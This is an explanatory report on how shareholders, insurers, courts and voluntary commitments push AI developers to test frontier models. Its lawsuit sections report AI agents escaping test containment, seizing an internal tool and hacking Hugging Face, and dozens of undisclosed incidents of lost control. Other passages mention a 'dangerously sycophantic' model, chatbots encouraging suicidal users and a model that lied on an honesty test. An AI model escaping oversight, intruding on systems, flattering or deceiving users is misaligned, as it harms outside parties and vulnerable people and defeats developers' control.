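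Economists use an *event study* to measure how investors react to a particular accident. They estimate how far a share would have moved with the market that day and attribute the rest of its movement to the news. Google's Bard chatbot provides a rough example. On 8 February 2023, after Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in an advertisement, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8 percent while the Nasdaq index fell by less than 2 percent. The difference of about six percentage points is large. The day's fall wiped out roughly $100 billion of Alphabet's market value, far more than it would have cost to check the advertisement.

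But one day's trading can't show how much of the fall was due to the error. Microsoft had announced an AI search engine the day before, and many investors feared that Google was falling behind. If that fear was the main reason for the fall, the lesson for Google's managers was to move faster. Anthropic's testing incidents in the summer of 2026 can't resolve this, because the company's shares were not yet trading.

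Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In 2024, the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines for using it. The proposal won 37.5 percent of the vote. A similar proposal at Microsoft in December 2023, about false information generated by AI, won about 21 percent. Such votes are usually advisory, but directors who ignore a third of their shareholders may find it harder to be re-elected. Neither proposal dealt with tests for catastrophic risks.

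At Anthropic, shareholders cannot pass a proposal for more testing without the founders' support, because a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

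This structure could help safety, because shareholders who want faster releases can't remove the board either. It also makes the company's caution depend on a few people. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

### How insurance can govern

An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing accidents than most shareholders do, because it pays for them. Insurers have used this position to set safety rules for more than a century. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became law in most American towns. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety opened in 1959 with money from car insurers, and carmakers have long designed their vehicles with its crash tests in mind. *The Insurance Industry's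 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives these examples.

Fire insurance shows how this works:

1. The insurer prices the risk. If 20 out of 10,000 similar warehouses burn down each year, at a cost of $500,000 each, the average claim per warehouse is $1,000 a year. The insurer might charge $1,400 to cover its expenses and profit.
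2. It offers better terms for precautions. If sprinklers halve the number of fires, they save the insurer $500 per warehouse each year. It can pass that on as a discount, and a $3,000 sprinkler system pays for itself in six years.
3. It inspects. An owner could take the discount and let the sprinklers rust, so the insurer sends someone to look, and may refuse to pay a claim if the owner broke the terms.
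4. It refuses the worst risks. A warehouse owner whose bank or tenants insist on insurance then has to fix the building or close it.

Refusing to insure an activity can be a very powerful way to stop it. CSIS says that in 2012, the United States and its allies cut off marine liability insurance for Iranian oil cargoes. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have this insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil.

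The same steps could lead an AI developer to test its systems. In the earlier example, a $40 million test cut the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the courts would make the company pay $5 billion for harm to others. An insurer that covered the whole $5 billion would expect to save $50 million if the company ran the test. It could lower the premium by up to that amount, and a discount of $40 million or more would cover the test. The insurer would also want to see the results, which gives the company a reason to choose a test that an outsider will accept.

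### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers judge new risks by nine criteria that the economist Baruch Berliner proposed in the 1980s. According to CSIS's summary of a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, generative AI fails three of them outright and meets most of the others only with difficulty. The three it fails concern how often losses happen, how large they can get, and how much the insurer knows about its client.

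The first problem is the lack of a loss history. The warehouse insurer had 10,000 buildings to learn from. Suppose an AI insurer has records of 50 frontier models, none of which caused a catastrophe. That record is compatible with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe per model, because at that rate 50 models in a row would cause no catastrophe about 8 percent of the time. It is also compatible with a chance of one in a million. The right premium differs by a factor of 50,000 between the two. The next model will also be able to do things the previous 50 could not, so the old record may not apply to it.

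Ordinary business losses from AI are easier to count, though they are growing fast. CSIS cites figures from the insurance start-up Testudo showing that US lawsuits over generative AI increased by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. An insurer that based its prices on the 2023 figures would have charged far too little.

Losses can also hit many clients at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, almost always between 70 and 130, at an average total cost of $100 million. Suppose instead that all 10,000 use the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that an update breaks it for everyone. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but in any year, including the first, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent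 chance of paying $10 billion. The second case is realistic because a handful of companies supply most of the leading models. CSIS compares this kind of risk to terrorism or a pandemic.

The worst cases are even harder to insure. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". In *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, Sellers (2026) reports that the cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal". A discount for good testing is worth little to a developer if nobody will insure the accident that the testing is meant to prevent.

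CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental failure. An insurer usually can't see which models a client runs, what the client uses them for, or whether the controls the client describes exist. Careless companies then have the most reason to buy insurance (*adverse selection*), and any company may become more careless once it has a policy (*moral hazard*). Shavell's warning about compulsory insurance also applies here. If insurers can't tell which companies test, insurance may lead to less testing.

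### The exclusions

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI, and insurers and clients generally take them to cover it, though insurers never charged for it. Many insurers now want to remove it. An *insurance exclusion* is a clause that takes a named kind of loss out of a policy. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued three for generative AI that took effect in January 2026:

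| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |

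Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer. Under CG 40 47, the insurer does not cover the injury, so the shop has to pay. Under CG 40 48, the insurer pays for the injury, but it would not pay if the chatbot had falsely called the customer a thief.

These forms are optional, and insurers need state regulators' approval for many such changes. The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The 80 percent is a share of requests, so we can't infer from it how many businesses have lost their cover. An approval lets an insurer add the exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, but some insurers may hold it in reserve or use it only for clients that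 worry them.

For testing, the wording of the forms matters more than the number. None of the three forms makes an exception for a careful company. A company that spent six months testing its chatbot loses the same cover as one that installed it in an afternoon, so the forms give neither a reason to test.

### Policies that depend on tests

A few insurers do reward testing. They mostly cover businesses that use AI or sell products built on it:

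| Insurer | What it covers | What it examines first |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents | Whether the agent passes the AIUC-1 tests |
| Armilla | A model that performs worse than expected, and resulting claims | The model's performance, in its own evaluation |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI product that misses a promised level of performance | The product's error rate and how the client tests it |
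| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | The client's uses of AI, compared with records of past lawsuits |

Munich Re's approach is closest to the fire insurer's. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation. If a seller promises that such a tool will misjudge no more than 4 percent of applications, and the tool misjudges 7 percent, an insurer can measure the failure and pay for it. Testudo relies less on a client's tests and more on what people have sued over.

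Larger insurers are also starting to address AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask clients a set of questions about how they manage AI before agreeing to provide cover. A questionnaire is a weak form of inspection, but someone at the client company has to find out the answers.

The available insurance cover is small compared with the lawsuits, which already involve billions of dollars. CSIS puts the highest limits on the specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per client and says OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has promised some customers uncapped indemnities.

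At these limits, insurance can't do much to make frontier developers test. An insurer with $300 million at stake saves $3 million on average when a test lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. Even if the insurer passed on all of that saving, the developer would recover less than a tenth of the test's $40 million cost. By contrast, a start-up selling a customer-service agent might spend $50,000 on tests and win both an insurance policy and a client that requires one.

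### Regulating by withdrawal

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States, and that it is "regulating by withdrawal". In earlier cases, insurers eventually told clients which precautions would get them cover, but with AI most have so far only withdrawn it. Since many businesses won't take risks they can't insure, CSIS expects this to slow adoption without making AI safer.

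The argument is strongest for medium-sized companies that have to show their customers proof of insurance, and weaker for frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have released models despite having far less insurance than they might need. When an exclusion means no insurer will pay, a company that can pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them, but it loses the outsider who would have inspected it and compared it with others. If the company is too small to pay, the exclusion mostly moves the loss to the victims.

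It is also uncertain how much insurers would improve safety if they stayed in the market. CSIS gives two different accounts of the closest precedent, insurance against hacking. In one passage, it says insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. In another, it says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to check clients' claims, so insurers could price the risk but could not make clients reduce it. If the second account is right, AI insurers could also end up using long questionnaires and few inspections. CSIS also acknowledges that insurers are unelected and have no duty to weigh the public interest beyond their own losses.

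CSIS proposes four remedies:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which pilots report near misses. CSIS considers this the cheapest remedy and the one that the other three depend on.
- State insurance regulators would form a working group with the federal government before the present exclusions become the standard wording.
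- Governments would license *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that certify AI developers against safety criteria, and speed up work on the standards they would use.
- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb.

The database would help most with common failures. If 400 companies reported what their agents had deleted or bought by mistake, an insurer could begin to calculate a premium. The database would help little with a catastrophe that has never happened, though reports of near misses, such as a model getting out of its test environment, might give some warning. Verification would more directly give insurers the information they lack, provided that unsafe models rarely pass the verifier's tests.

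The backstop would follow the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in layers. Each reactor operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to a total of around $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. Applied to AI, the middle layer would make each developer pay for its rivals' accidents, giving each a reason to care how the others test. But a developer that expected the government to pay for the worst disasters under the top layer would have less reason to prevent them, unless Congress made testing a condition of the protection.

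## Do lawsuits make companies test more?

Insurers charge for liability cover because a court might make their client pay damages. Even without an AI statute, anyone hurt by an untested model can sue under the ordinary law on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices. Companies have added safeguards for teenagers soon after lawsuits over chatbots, but it is less clear that the threat of a lawsuit makes anyone test for catastrophes.

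### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clear out its old files. The agent strays into a neighbouring clinic's network and deletes its allergy records, and a patient nearly dies after receiving a drug that the missing record warned against. To win a negligence case against the agent's developer, the patient must prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The developer owed the patient reasonable care. Companies generally owe this to anyone their conduct could foreseeably injure, including strangers. If the developer's own tests had shown agents wandering into other people's systems, it could hardly call the accident unforeseeable.
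2. **Breach.** The developer fell below the standard of care. The patient's lawyers would ask which tests it ran, how long they took, and what it did about the results.
3. **Causation.** The carelessness led to the injury. If the developer skipped a test, the patient has to show that the test would probably have revealed the fault and that fixing it would have prevented the accident.
4. **Damage.** The patient's injury is enough. A business that lost only income might recover nothing. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near a huge gas leak.

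Before trial, each side can demand the other's documents, a process called *discovery*. The patient's lawyers could use it to get the internal report behind the public system card and the emails in which staff argued about the launch date.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung describe three situations in which a developer might be liable. According to Wildeford's summary in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a company might carelessly develop an AI that creates a destructive computer worm, its system might pursue a goal in a harmful way, or the company might fail to take reasonable precautions against malicious users. The last kind of case is probably the hardest to win, because the developer can blame the malicious user. But the law does not always accept that excuse, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier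 and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their own security was inadequate.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in lawsuits by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable or that their own conduct did not cause it.

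### Why common practice does not settle the matter

Courts judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that this gives voluntary commitments some legal force, because a precaution that experts endorse and many companies adopt can become the best practice that courts expect. Kierans and colleagues make the same argument about voluntary standards such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. If most frontier developers let outside virologists test a model before release, a developer that doesn't will have to explain why if it is sued.

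Custom can also protect careless companies. If every developer gives outside testers a week, a week begins to look reasonable. A case about tugboats limits this defence. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews had missed the storm warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable in 1932 because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

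Hand turned the idea into a formula in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under the formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident times the harm the accident would do. This resembles the earlier decision rule for testing, except that the court counts harm to everyone. The $40 million test in the earlier example lowered society's expected loss by $230 million, so a jury that believed those numbers could find the company negligent even if none of its rivals ran the test.

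The numbers are harder to believe for AI tests than they were for radios, whose usefulness in a storm was well known by 1932. A developer can argue that a new test for sabotage is unproven, that experts disagree about what it measures, and that no one knows the chance of a catastrophe within a factor of a thousand. *The T.J. Hooper* would help a victim most where a test is cheap, well understood and plainly relevant, such as checking whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users.

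### Defective products and misleading promises

Under strict *product liability*, a company can be liable even if it was careful. An injured person has to show that a product was defective, through its design or a lack of warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. Test records can matter even more than in a negligence case. Under the California Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, once the victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which is hard to do without test results.

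In the United States, judges still decide case by case whether software counts as a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Even where software counts as a product, product liability is poorly suited to harm that a model causes inside a laboratory, before the company has sold it.

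Deception law, by contrast, applies to what a company says. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty in itself, but a company that says it runs a test and doesn't may have misled its customers. In 2024, the Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general concluded that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. It paid no penalty, so the case mainly shows that a state can challenge the test scores a company publishes.

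Investors can sue over false safety statements too. The rules for a prospectus are strict, but for most other statements, shareholders have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that the truth would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague statements such as "safety is our highest priority", which they call *puffery*. A company can therefore reduce its risk of deception suits either by keeping its promises or by making them vaguer.

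### The main cases

| Case | Filed | Main claims | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unfair competition | OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 |
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | 1 June 2026 | Deception, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Florida requested a temporary injunction on 28 September |
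| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology against OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | Computer crime, through unfair-competition law | OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" |
| Public Citizen and others against five AI companies | 12 November 2026 | Unfair competition | No ruling |
| California against OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Public nuisance, unfair competition | No ruling |

Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas expressed in its chats, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling made similar suits easier to bring. But the company and Google, which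 Garcia had also sued, settled before trial, so no jury decided what testing a reasonable chatbot company would have done.

Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. The Raines' lawsuit centers on the allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers said OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If such warnings exist in writing, they could help prove that the harm was foreseeable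 and that OpenAI carelessly accepted the risk.

States have since sued OpenAI as well. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims in Florida's suit, which seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's web page about parental controls with the words "Not so." In September, Florida asked the court to block the development of models without independent oversight. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California sued over hacking.

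### Three suits about dangerous development

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff for a lawsuit over the break-in at the company, but it tried to negotiate instead. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A company that depends on good relations with AI developers may well prefer negotiation to years in court.

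Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued instead. It is acting on its own behalf, not for a class of victims, and asks for court orders rather than damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission. To sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it was itself harmed, so it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. This may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy.

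LASST's account of the weeks before the attack would also matter in a negligence case. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If a court accepts these dates, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

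California's case is broader, covering both deception and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls. The company's safety statements are therefore evidence in the deception part of the case. A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, and a state might bring such a claim over a polluted river. It lets California sue over a continuing danger without waiting for each victim to come forward.

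*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The investigation brought out facts that OpenAI's voluntary reports had left out, even without a judgment. OpenAI told Boone that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the argument that the whole industry has the same problem is only a partial defence.

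California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counts 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, or one percent of the $40 million test in the earlier example. But courts can count misleading statements instead, and a company may make many of those. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. An order on how to contain tests could influence OpenAI more than the fines.

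The nonprofits' suit of 12 November goes much further. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law and quote the companies' executives on the danger of their own technology. The practices they call unlawful include using AI to improve AI and developing superintelligence, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

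A judge may be reluctant to stop an entire industry under a general consumer-protection law, especially while Congress is considering bills on the same subject. The suit would also do little directly to encourage testing, because a company could not avoid the requested freeze by testing its models better. Executives may become less frank because the plaintiffs are using their warnings against them, as Anthropic had feared in its prospectus less than three weeks earlier.

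### What companies changed after the suits

Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline. In December 2024, days after two families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. It added reports for parents in March 2025. In October 2025, it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations and begin checking users' ages.

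OpenAI also responded quickly. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said parental controls were coming, which it launched on 29 September 2025. It already tested models on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and in October it reported adding emotional dependence and other mental-health emergencies to the standard tests for every new release. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version.

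The timing suggests that the suits had some effect, particularly where a company made an announcement on the same day as a suit. The later changes are harder to attribute because companies also faced other pressures. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children. In October, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and US senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban. Meta also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October, after months of bad press. The suits led to much of the press coverage and provided many of the examples that legislators cited, so they may have worked partly through these other pressures.

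The timing suggests that the lawsuits did not prompt OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had paused some training and announced tighter containment by the end of August, a month before LASST sued. But it may already have been preparing for court. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general told the company early in August to preserve every record of the intrusion, and a company that receives such a letter knows it may later be asked what it did next.

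Lawsuits can also end in terms that bind a company for years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a coalition of state attorneys general over the harm its social networks do to children. According to the California Attorney General, Meta must check users' ages, limit children's time on its platforms and accept an independent auditor. No court has imposed anything similar on a frontier developer, but a group of states could seek a settlement that requires particular tests, which none of the AI safety laws described earlier requires.

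### Where lawsuits fall short

Garcia and the Raines had chat logs that connected a particular product to a particular death. The victims of a pathogen would have no such evidence, and the attacker might have used several models. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier couldn't tell which company had made it. The court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those manufacturers had all sold the same drug. AI models differ in what they can do and how well their safeguards work, and a court might not want to make a careful developer pay for harm done with another company's model.

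Liability also deters developers less once the damage exceeds what they own, as the earlier worked example showed. Kierans and colleagues similarly point out that the legal cap on liability for nuclear power does not limit the harm itself.

Courts are slow. Several California counties and cities pursued lead-paint makers from 2000 until 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million. The Meta settlement came almost three years after the states' main suits. Garcia's case took 15 months to settle, which is fast for a court but long enough for a developer to release several models. By the time the Raines sued over GPT-4o, OpenAI had already replaced it as ChatGPT's default model. A ruling on what testing was reasonable in 2024 may not help much in judging how a company tested a 2027 model.

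Many users have also agreed to give up their right to a trial. OpenAI's terms require most disputes with American consumers to go to *arbitration*, where a private arbitrator decides, and forbid class actions. Someone who lost $200 because of a faulty answer has little reason to pursue the claim alone. Arbitration is usually private, so it reveals few test records and sets no precedent. These clauses mostly block claims by customers, who can at least switch to another product. They do not bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, or a state enforcing its own laws.

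### Do test records help the other side?

A company's lawyers might worry that every test creates a document that could be used against the company in court. The classic example is the Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. A boy named Richard Grimshaw suffered severe burns in such a crash, and in 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, partly because of evidence that Ford knew about the danger and could have fixed it cheaply.

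The worry is more serious for AI than for cars, because every frontier model fails some of its safety tests. In SecureBio's tests, for instance, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards let through some requests they should have refused. A lawyer for someone harmed by such a request could argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards would fail and released the model anyway. The new GPT-5's improved self-harm score poses the same problem, because it also documents that the old version fell short in 23 percent of the difficult conversations.

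Some evidence from computer security suggests that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with hacking incidents, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often took charge of the investigation to keep it confidential, and sometimes told investigators not to write a final report. This protected the company in court but made it harder for its engineers to learn from the attack. An AI developer could likewise keep an embarrassing evaluation confidential or avoid writing it up.

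Having no test records is also a legal risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers and held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. By that standard, a developer that never checked whether its chatbot encourages suicide can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. Its failure to check is evidence of negligence, and stronger evidence if its competitors all run such a test. The rules of evidence also give some protection to companies that add a safety measure after an accident, because in American federal courts a victim generally can't use that measure to prove that the company had been negligent.

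Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation lowers a company's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records of how a company manages risk can help it in court and make insurance easier to get. But this research reflects what people in another industry expected, not the outcomes of AI cases.

A company's test records will probably help it in court if it finds a fault, fixes it and records a second test, but they could be ruinous if it launches on schedule without fixing the fault. Developers are therefore most tempted to avoid testing when they suspect a problem they can't fix, which is also when the public most needs the test. The victim's burden of proof adds to the temptation. If the company skipped a test, the victim has to convince a jury that the test would have found the fault, whereas a failed test removes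 that doubt.

In California's suit, the harm came from the testing itself, so developers may run fewer dangerous tests if they conclude that such tests lead to lawsuits. If they instead blame poor containment for the suit, they will spend more on containment, which is what the attorney general says he wants. A clear ruling on which safeguards OpenAI lacked would encourage that spending more than a large settlement with no explanation.

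California's SB 53 requires reports from large developers, so they can no longer avoid creating records altogether, but they can still keep their assessments shallow. A lawyer who later questioned a shallow assessment would need an expert to tell the jury what a better test would have found.

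## Do companies keep their safety promises under competition?

Most lawsuits over AI begin after someone has been hurt. Until then, whether a company keeps its promise to test carefully depends largely on its own willingness. AI developers have made such promises to two US presidents, at an international summit and in their own safety frameworks. They have kept many of those that required little of them. Their promises to hold back a model or stop training have proved much weaker, although OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026.

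### What 16 companies promised the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, with outside help, for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to share information about risks, reward people who report flaws, and protect their *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, from thieves who could copy and run them. The other four commitments covered marking AI-made images and sound, reporting what models can and can't do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

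In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 363 of them, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

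The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The three that did best on this measure, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of its three indicators.

| Part of the promise | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
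|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

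Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this kind of reporting. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks they had promised to, which few customers would have noticed.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their promises. The average for marking AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, but half the companies made no models that produce them and automatically received full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child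 sexual exploitation.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have protected its model weights well without saying so. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security measures in detail, since the description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without becoming less secure.

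A point also doesn't prove that the promise changed what the company did. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would use outside testers. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average and those that signed that September scored 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fit the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and a group of similar companies that never signed.

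The scores also describe the companies at a single date, so they can't show whether companies keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model.

### The Seoul promise to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, many of which had made earlier commitments, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A few others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say in it what level of risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model at all.

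Companies were slow even to publish their safety frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, found 12 frameworks to assess in late 2025, so at least four signatories of the Seoul promise had not published one. It scored the 12 against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any of the frameworks specified what AI ability would make the company pause development, which was the most demanding part of the promise.

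xAI did set one exact limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts what happened to it on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months late. The new version barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent.

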